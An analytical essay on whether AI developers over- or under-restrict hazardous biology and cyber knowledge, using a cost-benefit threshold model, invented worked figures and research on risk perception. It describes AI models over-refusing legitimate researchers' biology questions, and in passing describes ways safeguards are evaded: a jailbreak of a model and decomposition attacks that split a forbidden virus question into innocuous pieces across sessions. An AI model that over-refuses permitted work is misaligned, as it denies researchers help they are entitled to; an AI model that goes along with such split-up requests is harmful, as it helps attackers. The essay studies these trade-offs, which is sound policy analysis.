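# Does uneven measurement push AI developers to restrict hazardous knowledge too much or too little?

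## The restriction decision and what a developer can measure

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large language models, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. The models learn from enormous collections of text that include biology and chemistry textbooks and research papers, so a capable model picks up both knowledge that helps people cure diseases and knowledge that could help someone cause them. Each developer has to decide how much hazardous knowledge its models may hold, how much they may share, and with whom.

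A developer can count some consequences of a restriction but misses others that are equally important, a problem called *measurability asymmetry*. The developer knows its revenue exactly and hears from annoyed customers within hours, but it never learns about the drug that a blocked chemist failed to find or the attack that a frustrated poisoner gave up on.

People who agree that measurement is uneven can still disagree about which way it pushes developers. One view is that catastrophes are vivid and lost benefits are invisible, so developers drift into *over-restriction*, withholding more than would be best if all benefits and harms to everyone were counted. The opposing view is that developers count revenue and complaints, while the rare and very large harms would fall mostly on other people. That would lead to *under-restriction*, or withholding less than would be best. Both views are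 claims about a decision whose structure is simple enough to write down.

### Ways of restricting a model

Some biological knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used for both legitimate research and serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as the most obvious example, because they contain the living germ, usually in a weakened form, and their makers have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. If someone asks a model how to make a virus grow better in culture, the question could come from a vaccine maker or from someone who wants the virus itself. Wybitul (2025) concludes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges only the text of a request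 will turn away some legitimate users and help some adversaries wherever it draws the line.

Developers can restrict hazardous knowledge in several ways. *Data filtering* keeps hazardous material out of the text from which a model learns. *Unlearning* removes knowledge that a model has already acquired. Wybitul is doubtful about unlearning because a capability is hard to define, trace to particular training texts and remove without side effects, and because many of the methods mask the knowledge without removing it. Even when filtering or unlearning works, it makes the knowledge unavailable to every user, including vaccine makers.

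*Refusal training* leaves the hazardous knowledge in place and trains the model to decline certain requests. A *refusal* is a model's visible failure to help with a request on safety grounds. A model trained this way can respond to context, and will answer a nurse's question about a toxin that it would decline from someone who has announced a grudge. But users can invent that context, for example by claiming to work at a vaccine institute.

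A *safety classifier* is a separate automated system that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. Anthropic builds its biology classifier from written rules about which content to allow and which to safeguard. Its staff turn the rules into training examples and train a small model on them. One can picture such a classifier as scoring each request for suspected misuse and blocking those that score above a *threshold*, so a higher threshold is more permissive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of requests that the company believes are probably benign but blocks anyway because a few may be harmful.

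Instead of refusing a blocked request, a system can use a *fallback*, which sends the request to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its strongest model for the general public, in June 2026, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told users when this happened. Anthropic reasoned that getting an answer from a good older model is a far better experience than getting no answer. A fallback also gives malicious users some help, but no more than the weaker model can provide.

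*Trusted access* programmes give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is open only to people and organisations that the company has verified. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists and defenders of computer systems to apply for access to the next version. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers similar access to selected institutions after OpenAI examines their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

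Developers combine these methods, and they can also withhold a model altogether, which matters when judging a restriction. Anthropic says that the alternative to Fable 5's very broad biology classifier was to delay general release by weeks or months. If so, blocking biology gave programmers and lawyers earlier access, and comparing the block with a world in which biologists had Fable 5 in June would overstate the harm it did.

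### The four outcomes

A request comes from a legitimate or malicious user, and the system answers or blocks it. For simplicity, the table treats legitimate users' requests as harmless and malicious users' requests as harmful. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it answers.

| Outcome | Who observes it | How soon | Who bears the cost |
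|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request, answered | The user; the developer, through usage and revenue | At once, though a discovery that grows out of the answer may take years | Nobody; the user, the developer and later the public share a benefit |
| Legitimate request, blocked (false positive) | The user, if the refusal or fallback is visible; the developer sees a block but cannot be sure it was a mistake | At once for the annoyance; usually never for the lost result | The user and whoever would have gained from the work; the developer loses some revenue and goodwill |
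| Malicious request, answered (false negative) | At first only the malicious user; the developer, if it investigates the account; everyone, if an attack follows | Possibly months later, possibly never | Victims and the public; the developer, so far as lawsuits, regulation or lost custom reach it |
| Malicious request, blocked | The malicious user; the developer sees a block but may never learn the intent | At once for the block; never for the harm that did not happen | The malicious user; the people who would have been victims gain and do not know it |

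The developer's log records what the system did but not what the user wanted, so a blocked vaccine maker and a blocked poisoner leave the same entry. In 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down research which could have contributed to biological weapons. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, noted that the company could not determine whether the work was legitimate or nefarious, even though a dedicated team had picked out and studied these cases. Nobody studies an ordinary block in an ordinary session this way. Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions at launch therefore measures how often blocks occurred. The share of those blocks that were mistakes is much harder to measure.

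It is just as hard to tell whether an answered request was harmful, and if the developer finds out, it does so by investigating accounts after the answers have gone out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests and missed others. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude. Anthropic says its view of the wider programme was limited. Before AI companies could look into their own logs, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered this kind of work from recovered hardware and public sources.

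The last column of the table shows a second problem, separate from what the developer can observe. A harm is *externalized* when it falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer might foresee a harm perfectly and still give it little weight because strangers would suffer it. The same holds for benefits. If an answer leads to a cheaper vaccine, the developer receives only the subscription fee, and the rest of the benefit goes to patients.

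### When to answer

For a single request, let *p* be the probability that the sender is malicious, given the wording, the account's history, any credentials, and anything else the developer can see. Let *B* be the benefit of answering a legitimate sender. Let *H* be the expected harm of answering a malicious one, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by the chance that this one answer causes it.

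*B* and *H* both measure a difference from what would happen otherwise. *H* counts only *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model beyond what other sources give, so a fact found in any library adds little to it. If the system falls back on a weaker model, *B* and *H* both shrink to the difference between the strong model's answer and the weaker one's.

Answering brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected harm of *pH*. Blocking brings neither. Answering is the better choice when the first exceeds the second, and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*H* turns that condition into a rule about odds:

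answer when *p*/(1 − *p*) < *B*/*H*.

The left side is the odds that the sender is malicious. The right side is a cut-off that depends only on how much good a helpful answer does relative to the damage a harmful one does. If a harmful answer does a thousand times more damage than a helpful one does good, the system should answer as long as the odds of malice are below 1 to 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies whenever someone must act on an uncertain label. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for donated kidneys, which a transplant system can offer either in the standard sequence or outside it. If wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence carries a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out carries a loss of β, the system should keep the kidney in sequence when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). When β is one half, that threshold is two-thirds. *What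 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to the release of a whole model. If deploying an unsafe model is *L* times worse than delaying a safe one, the best policy is to deploy when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/*L*. In the notation for single requests, *L* is *H*/*B*.

So much for the best rule. An actual developer gives weight to only part of what is at stake. Let the *benefit weight* *b* be the share of the true benefit that counts in its decision, and the *harm weight* *h* the share of the true harm. The harm weight can exceed 1, if fear exaggerates the danger. The developer then compares (1 − *p*)*bB* with *p* times *hH*, and its rule becomes:

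answer when *p*/(1 − *p*) < (*b*/*h*) × (*B*/*H*).

If *h* is larger than *b*, the cut-off is too low and the developer over-restricts, blocking requests that the system should answer. If *b* is larger than *h*, the developer under-restricts. If the two are equal, the cut-off is right, however small they are. A company that captures a hundredth of the benefit and bears a hundredth of the harm sets the same threshold as a public-spirited company would. But it has much less reason to pay for a better classifier, because it would gain only a hundredth of what everyone together would gain from one.

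### What goes into the weights

Each weight is the product of three factors. The share observed is the part of the true benefit or harm that appears in the developer's evidence, whether as revenue, complaints, test results or forecasts. The share borne is the part that falls on the developer itself. Salience measures how much the developer overweights what it has observed because it is vivid, or underweights it because it is dull. A salience of 1 means it does neither. One weakness of this split is that a harm with no observed share gets a weight of zero, however frightening it is. Forecasts and laboratory tests therefore have to count as observation, or the model would give no weight to a catastrophe that has never happened.

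Those who think developers restrict too much argue that developers observe only a small share of the benefit, since nobody sees a discovery that wasn't made, and that the harm is highly salient, since everyone can picture an epidemic. Those who think developers restrict too little argue that a developer would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe it caused. They add that developers observe only a small share of the harm, since most misuse goes unseen, while figures on revenue and complaints come in daily. The two sides do disagree about how much of the benefit a developer observes, but partly because they mean different benefits. Developers observe the commercial benefit well, and its share of *B* depends on how much of an answer's value goes to patients and others who never paid for it.

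The remaining claims are compatible. A catastrophe can be vivid to a developer even if the harm falls on others, and a company can track cancelled subscriptions closely without seeing lost discoveries. The direction of the error depends on the product of all the factors, so being right about one of them does not settle it.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose answering a legitimate biology question is worth $20, and answering a malicious one has a 1-in-5,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion harm, so that *H* is $2 million. A harm like this, very large but with a very small probability, is called a *tail harm*. The best cut-off is $20 divided by $2 million, or odds of 1 in 100,000.

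A developer with *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.01 multiplies that cut-off by ten and answers any request with odds of harm below 1 in 10,000. A request with odds of 1 in 50,000 has an expected harm of $2 million divided by 50,000, or $40, and a benefit of $20, so the system should block it. But the developer counts only $2 of the benefit and 40 cents of the harm, so the system answers, and the world is $20 worse off on average.

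A developer with *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5 has a cut-off of 1 in 500,000, five times stricter than the best cut-off. A request with odds of 1 in 200,000 has an expected harm of $10 and a benefit of $20, so the developer should answer it. But the developer counts only $2 of the benefit and $5 of the harm, so it blocks the request, which loses $10 of net value. Over a few million users, either mistake becomes large.

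The two companies may be more alike than they look. Here is one way to build up their weights, again with invented figures:

| Weight | Share observed | Share borne | Salience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit weight *b*, both developers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harm weight *h*, looser developer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Harm weight *h*, stricter developer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.5 |

The two companies observe the same things, bear the same shares, and would each escape 98% of the cost of a disaster, so they differ only in how much they fear one. In this set-up the errors cancel at a salience of 10, where *h* equals *b*. Vivid catastrophes therefore cause over-restriction only if developers exaggerate the harm enough to more than offset the cost that falls on outsiders. Likewise, a developer that escapes most of the cost doesn't necessarily restrict too little, because most of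 the benefit may also go to outsiders, or fear may make up the difference.

### Better classifiers and looser thresholds

A model's refusal rate does not show whether its developer restricts too much or too little, or even whether that has changed, because it combines two things that need to be kept separate.

Moving a given classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that one such filter let fewer harmful prompts through at stricter settings but refused more legitimate ones. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector of unsafe requests to models that handle both images and text, finds that an operator can shift this balance without retraining the detector or the model behind it. Its experiments use a setting that favours fewer false refusals, which it presents as a choice that other deployments may make differently.

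A better classifier, by contrast, can reduce both errors at once because it separates the two kinds of request more accurately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives a million biology requests, ten of them malicious, with *B* and *H* as before.

| Set-up | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 200,000 | 2 of 10 | $8 million |
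| Better classifier | 50,000 | 1 of 10 | $3 million |
| Old classifier, looser threshold | 50,000 | 6 of 10 | $13 million |

Users would see the same improvement from the better classifier and the looser threshold, because each removes three-quarters of the false alarms. But the better classifier reduces the total harm from errors by more than half, while the looser threshold increases it by more than half. The difference comes entirely from the malicious requests that the system answered, which a developer is slowest to discover.

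Telling the cases apart requires looking at both kinds of error. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of models on cybersecurity requests, combines them in a measure called refusal quality, which is the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal, minus one. The old classifier in the table scores 0.6, the better one 0.85 and the loosened one 0.35. This ranking is correct, but partly by luck, because refusal quality weights a percentage point of either error equally. That matches the true costs only when the total benefit at stake across legitimate requests equals the total harm at stake across malicious ones. Here each is about $20 million. If one request in the million were malicious instead of ten, a percentage point of false positives would matter ten times as much as a point of false negatives, but refusal quality would still weight them equally.

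A developer's measurements also depend on its choice of test prompts. In the Jev experiments, the share of harmful prompts answered stayed low over a wide range of thresholds on AdvBench, a common collection of harmful prompts. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, which the filter classified with less confidence, the share rose substantially as the threshold went up. A developer that tested only on AdvBench could loosen its threshold considerably and see almost no change in the share answered.

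Developers' announcements seldom separate the causes of a change. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its biology safeguards with a classifier that was better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones and a boundary that admitted more requests, but it gave a single figure for the drop in fallbacks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for programmers using Fable 5.1, in part because it had changed the rule about what to block and now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Mistakes can also decline while the safety margin widens. Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber capabilities, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

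Decisions to tighten restrictions are just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a *jailbreak* of Fable 5, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. That means *H* was small for those requests, and the extra blocking needs some other justification.

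### Where the model is too simple

A single cut-off doesn't suit every request, because the stakes differ. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories (prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign tasks such as debugging) and intends its classifiers to treat each differently. Biology requests vary too, and a question about a blood test has a very different value of *H* from one about the outer shell of a virus. If the harm at stake were $2,000 instead of $2 million, the cut-off for a $20 benefit would be odds of 1 in 100. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on similar grounds that refusing by topic is too crude, and proposes rating requests on several dimensions so that developers with different tolerances for risk can set different policies.

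The stakes of the same request also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, assuming no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output no longer provides any uplift. A threshold that was right at launch can become too strict within months because competitors have caught up.

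Malicious users also adapt, which changes *p*. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden question about altering a virus into mundane questions about surface proteins and antibodies. Each question looks like coursework, so a rule that is applied to each request separately will allow them all. The Yemeni group split its project across sessions in this way so that no single session revealed the purpose.

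Because attackers adapt, a developer has a reason to block some requests that the simple rule would allow. Anthropic argues that its safety margin absorbs minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that are probably harmless. If so, blocking those requests also makes the dangerous ones harder to reach, a benefit that *B*/*H* for a single request leaves out. Some of what looks like over-restriction case by case may therefore come from maintaining this margin. The model doesn't determine how wide the margin should be.

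Trusted access changes *p* directly. Wybitul argues for credentials because they are harder to fake than a story in a prompt. Suppose a virology request from an anonymous account has odds of malice of 1 in 10,000, and verification makes malicious senders a hundred times rarer relative to legitimate ones. The odds then fall to 1 in a million. With the stakes and threshold of the worked example unchanged, the system should block the anonymous request but answer the verified one.

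The most serious limit is *H*, because the 1-in-5,000 chance used in the example is a placeholder. If *H* were 1 in 50, the best cut-off would be 1 in 10 million; if it were 1 in 500,000, the best cut-off would be 1 in 1,000. That ten-thousandfold range is much larger than distortions of five or ten times, and testing narrows it only a little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a delay. That regulator needs at least 915 trials if the rate of harm in question is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000, which is beyond existing practice. Those trials measure failures that testers can provoke in a laboratory, but nobody can run trials to learn how often an answer to a malicious user ends in a $10 billion disaster.

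The probabilities on the other side of the rule are hardly more certain. To confirm that requests a classifier rates at 1 in 100,000 are malicious that often, a developer would have to establish the intent behind hundreds of thousands of them, and Anthropic could not do so for a handful of cases it had singled out. In practice a company sets a margin that feels prudent, and an outsider who wants to criticise it has to infer the odds. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which found that refusal rates varied widely between providers, calls the acceptable level of dual-use risk "a sliding scale set by human values". Values are part of the explanation, but ignorance about *H* would produce the same variation. A developer that stops answering at odds of 1 in 500,000 may be five times too strict, or it may estimate *H* at $10 million, have no bias in its weights, and set the cut-off exactly where that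 estimate puts it.

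## The view that developers restrict too much

People who think developers restrict too much believe that *h* usually exceeds *b*, because lost benefits go unseen while catastrophes are vivid. The ideas behind this argument predate language models and come mostly from a French pamphleteer and a few psychologists and legal scholars.

### Costs that nobody sees

In his 1850 pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, Bastiat argued that an action has a series of effects, and only the first appears together with its cause. The rest come later, and "we are lucky if we foresee them". In his example, a boy breaks a window and his father pays a glazier six francs to fix it. Onlookers console the father by saying that accidents keep glaziers in work. They notice the glazier's gain but overlook the shoemaker, who might have sold the father a pair of shoes for the same six francs, because nothing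 visible happened to him.

When a company blocks a question about a virus, its safety team can point to the block as evidence of its work. Answering the question might have helped lead to a treatment some years later, but a patient who would have received that treatment doesn't know the conversation took place, so he can't complain about the block.

Later in the pamphlet, Bastiat considers a proposal to discharge 100,000 soldiers who cost French taxpayers 100 million francs. If France needs the soldiers for its security, he has no objection to paying them, and he calls their protection "a benefit purchased at the price of a sacrifice". He objects only to people who present the sacrifice as a gain. By this reasoning, a developer should count the lost research before deciding whether to block, but may still block.

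The analogy also has two weaknesses. Bastiat knows the father had six francs to spend, so he can be sure that some tradesman lost business. Blocking a question causes no such certain loss, because most questions lead to no discovery even when a model answers them, and a determined researcher may get the answer from a colleague the same day. An attack that a block prevented is also just as invisible as a drug that it prevented. The analogy therefore supports the view that developers restrict too much only if people imagine the attack more readily than the drug, and there is a psychological reason why they do.

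### Dangers that are easy to picture

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it in a series of experiments on 877 people. In the best known experiment, people judged that letters such as K are more often the first letter of an English word than the third. These letters are more often third, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

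News coverage may be one such thing. Read the Sequences' *Availability* recounts a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. The subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. These results fit the over-restriction view unusually well, because the same bias that leads people to overestimate violent deaths also leads them to underestimate deaths from disease, and much of the blocked research would have been about disease.

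AI companies regularly see memorable examples of alarming answers from their models. Journalists publish transcripts of chatbots discussing weapons. *Red teams*, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, look for alarming answers and show executives the worst ones in full. No matching team searches the logs for cures that a refusal prevented, and it is hard to see what evidence such a team could show.

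Fear may also stop people from considering how likely a danger is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people tend to disregard how unlikely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, reports two experiments. In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in their water. The amount did not vary even though the risk varied tenfold. In the other, people named the payment they would want for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked for no more when the shock was certain than when its probability was 1%.

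These results suggest roughly how large the salience factor could be. Suppose people would pay the same to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 as a risk of 1 in 1,000. If that price is right for the larger risk, it is ten times too high for the smaller one, so the salience factor is 10. In the worked example of the two developers, a factor of 10 was just enough to offset the fact that the developer would not bear most of a disaster's cost. The shock experiment is consistent with a factor of 100.

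But the same price could instead be right for the smaller risk and ten times too low for the larger. Insensitivity to probability shows that some of people's valuations are wrong, but not that they are too high. The over-restriction view must therefore also assume that people give small risks the weight that larger ones deserve. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, accepts something close to this for terrorism. He holds that public fear may greatly exceed the harm discounted by its probability, and that people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life.

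Caution doesn't settle the matter either, because every precaution creates hazards of its own, as Sunstein points out in *Precautions against What?* (2005). He thinks advice to be cautious often gives guidance only because some risks stand out and others don't. "When in doubt, block" seems prudent to someone picturing an attack but risky to someone waiting for a vaccine.

### How alarm spreads

In a company of thousands, individual misjudgements may add up instead of cancelling out. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain why in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. In an *availability cascade*, people voice a fear, which then comes to mind more easily for others, who voice it too. Some join in because they know little about the subject and take other people's apparent belief as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Those who deliberately start a cascade,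 whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", may be activists, officials, journalists or companies.

Their main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew around the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, the local press reported residents' fears. The Environmental Protection Agency found nothing threatening in early 1978, but the alarm grew. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised a campaign, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. People who questioned the danger risked being accused of helping with a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later discredited it.

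By then governments had agreed to move hundreds of families. Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites across the country, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. A 1982 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, based on 6,000 samples, found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein consider it unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

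This could happen on a smaller scale inside an AI company. An alarming transcript circulates, and engineers who know no biology defer to colleagues who seem worried. A biologist who thinks the answer is harmless might hesitate to be known for arguing that the model should discuss toxins. Other companies might then notice the tighter limits and assume that their competitor has found a danger. This scenario is plausible, but it is extrapolated from Love Canal and not based on observing any developer.

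Kuran and Sunstein picked their cases as examples of costly mistakes, and they admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' weakness for vivid examples. So the cases show that cascades can lead to excessive precautions, but not how often they do. Kuran and Sunstein add that alarm campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. The investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the cascade the most important idea he has come across in twenty years, warns in *Availability Cascades* that the size of a cascade is no measure of its topic's importance, so a much-discussed danger may still be a real one. A cascade can also lead to too little caution. In a company where everyone else is eager to release a model, a worried employee may keep quiet.

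In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a closer precedent, which concerns hazardous knowledge itself. In response to the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet about how to make bombs. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A company can tighten a classifier without a legislative process, though it can loosen one just as easily.

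### Blame

If investigators traced an epidemic to a chatbot's instructions, the public would soon know which company made it and which executives approved its release, but there would be no hearing about a drug that a chemist failed to discover because a model refused to help. Critics of drug regulators have long made the same complaint, that the public blames an agency for approving a harmful drug but not for the deaths caused by delaying a good one.

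Even when everyone judges the danger correctly, blame raises *h* by increasing the share of the harm that the developer bears. In the worked example, the developer bears 2% of the harm and receives 20% of the benefit. With a salience of 1, blame would have to raise the 2% to 20% to make the two weights equal, which for a $10 billion attack means a loss of $2 billion. A large company could well fear losing that much in business and reputation. An executive's incentives may be even more lopsided, since an attack could end their career, while a cure found in someone else's laboratory would do little to advance it. Indignation makes this worse. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* argues that people react excessively to fearsome risks partly because someone else has usually imposed them.

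Fear of blame makes a developer overcautious only to the extent that it expects harm to be traced to its model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, the fault is fairly easy to identify, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the products cause, and the companies have arguably given safety too little attention. A biological attack could resemble either case. If the police found a full transcript of the attacker's conversations with a model, its developer could not avoid blame. If the attacker had used three models and a university library, each company could blame the others.

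### From individuals to companies

Experiments on individuals support the availability heuristic and insensitivity to probability, but none of those described here involved AI executives setting thresholds. In the rest of the argument, Bastiat's point is about accounting, the evidence for cascades is historical, and the claim about blame relies on common observation of how organisations behave.

Several scholars have extended the psychology from individuals to institutions. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments and the law also neglect probabilities, because ordinary people run them and respond to public pressure. Viscusi and Gayer use policy examples to argue that behavioural and political biases affect governments as well. Applying this argument to companies is a further step, because a developer can employ specialists to estimate probabilities and loses money on needless blocks,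 which a government agency usually doesn't. Frustrated customers can also switch to competitors. But if biologists are a small part of the developer's business, the lost revenue may be too small to make it loosen its restrictions.

### Who makes the argument about AI

The most heated complaints come from researchers. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion thread on OpenAI's community forum, began with a user whose overnight research task was stopped by a biosecurity warning shortly before a deadline. A virologist in Taiwan wrote that he had asked whether infection with an enterovirus changes the acidity inside a cell. The system blocked the answer, and he believes the words "virus" and "replication" triggered the block. His university has no institutional account through which he could apply for trusted access. An immunology student in the United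 States suggested that OpenAI verify individual researchers every year, using background checks, transcripts and publications.

These people chose to complain, and nobody has checked their accounts. Their complaints show that OpenAI can see part of the harm from its restrictions, because several of them say they have switched to another company's model or may do so. But OpenAI can't see the result that the virologist would have got. Another participant comes close to describing a cascade when he guesses that negative news coverage of AI creates pressure for more guardrails.

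Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to making the full argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost when policies restrict access to AI. They also note that the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, relies on news reports and so reflects the biases in what gets reported. They expect safety controls built into a model either to block beneficial uses or to fail against adversaries who combine innocent-looking requests. Such controls can't distinguish, for instance, a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. In their later essay, they call restrictions on AI companies "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the firms that create the risk.

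Narayanan and Kapoor discuss unseen benefits, selective reporting and something close to blame, but they are mostly writing about governments, and they don't claim that executives at AI companies suffer from probability neglect. Their main objection is that controls on the model itself add little. They think defences work better further along the attacker's path, for example where companies screen orders for synthetic biology. They could be right about this even if developers measured everything perfectly.

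*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticises OpenAI and Meta for citing uncertain risks as a reason not to release their most capable models openly. It argues that precaution can do more harm than good when the evidence is thin and the forgone benefits are large. It doesn't use the psychology. Its claim that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages dates from August 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since.

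The commentary also argues that an estimate of risk should count for less when people have little confidence in it. This conflicts with the rule for answering requests, which depends on the average of the possible values of *H*. Suppose the $2 million in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so that *H* is equally likely to be $200,000 or $20 million. The average is then $10.1 million, about five times the original figure. Uncertainty of this kind is therefore a reason for a stricter threshold. The benefit *B* should be averaged in the same way, and a small chance of an important discovery would raise its average too.

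Some people who reject restrictions don't think that fear has exaggerated the danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner largely agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, and that even one could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that keeping models from wide use is the only way to manage the risk. Her objection therefore gives no reason to think that *h* is too high.

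Developers acknowledge that restrictions can sacrifice benefits. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when that downside is worth accepting. In its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI aims to give users as much help and freedom as it can while limiting harm. These companies have at least considered the shoemaker, though they may still give him too little weight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how much good AI could do and how serious its risks are. If he is right, *b* and *h* are both too low, and the direction of the error depends on which is underestimated more.

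### Catastrophes without precedent

The psychology is also a reason to doubt the over-restriction view. If people judge likelihood by the examples that come to mind, they will probably underrate an event that has no examples. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein worries about neglect as well as overreaction, and says that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things really went wrong. Nobody is known to have caused a mass-casualty epidemic with the help of an AI model, so people can't be reminded of such a case.

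Pandemic policy gives the objection some support. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics, which would be surprising if the horror of epidemics reliably led to excessive precautions. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020), the political scientist Margaret Kosal said that a lack of creativity and a narrow focus on complex technologies had limited how well scientists and policymakers could anticipate the next misuse of a technology. If she is right, a developer could worry too much about well-known dangers and too little about the ones nobody has thought of.

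Defenders of the over-restriction view can reply that biological attack already gets plenty of attention. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* opens with a passage about the weeks after September 11, 2001, when Americans were asking whether terrorists would wage germ warfare and some were buying gas masks. The anthrax letters followed, and later a real pandemic. Novelists and film-makers have used engineered plagues for decades, and AI developers pay people to think about them. People can easily imagine every part of an epidemic that began with a chatbot, even though such an epidemic would be new.

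This reply is more convincing about the chance of an attack than about its size. The anthrax letters killed five people. Someone who remembers them may overestimate the chance of another such attack and still fail to grasp an epidemic that kills millions. Because *H* depends on both chance and size, that person's estimate of it could be too high for attacks like the anthrax letters but far too low overall.

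A developer could test some of this by comparing how strictly its classifier treats hazards that differ in fame but have similar expected damage, such as a notorious human virus and an obscure crop disease. If vividness drives the limits, requests about the virus should face a stricter threshold. The developer would only have to judge that the two hazards are about equally harmful, which partly avoids the problem that nobody knows *H*. The comparison would show which topics get too much attention relative to others, but the limits on all of them might still be too strict or too lax.

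The timing of restrictions can also help distinguish fear from neglect. If fear drives restrictions, developers should tighten them after an alarming news story even when it reveals nothing new about what models can do. If developers neglect unprecedented events, their limits should be lax until the first serious attack and then tighten abruptly. Developers restricted biology before any known attack of this kind, and Anthropic did so very broadly when it launched Claude Fable 5, so they have not ignored the danger altogether. But early restrictions show only that *h* is above zero, not that it is above *b*.

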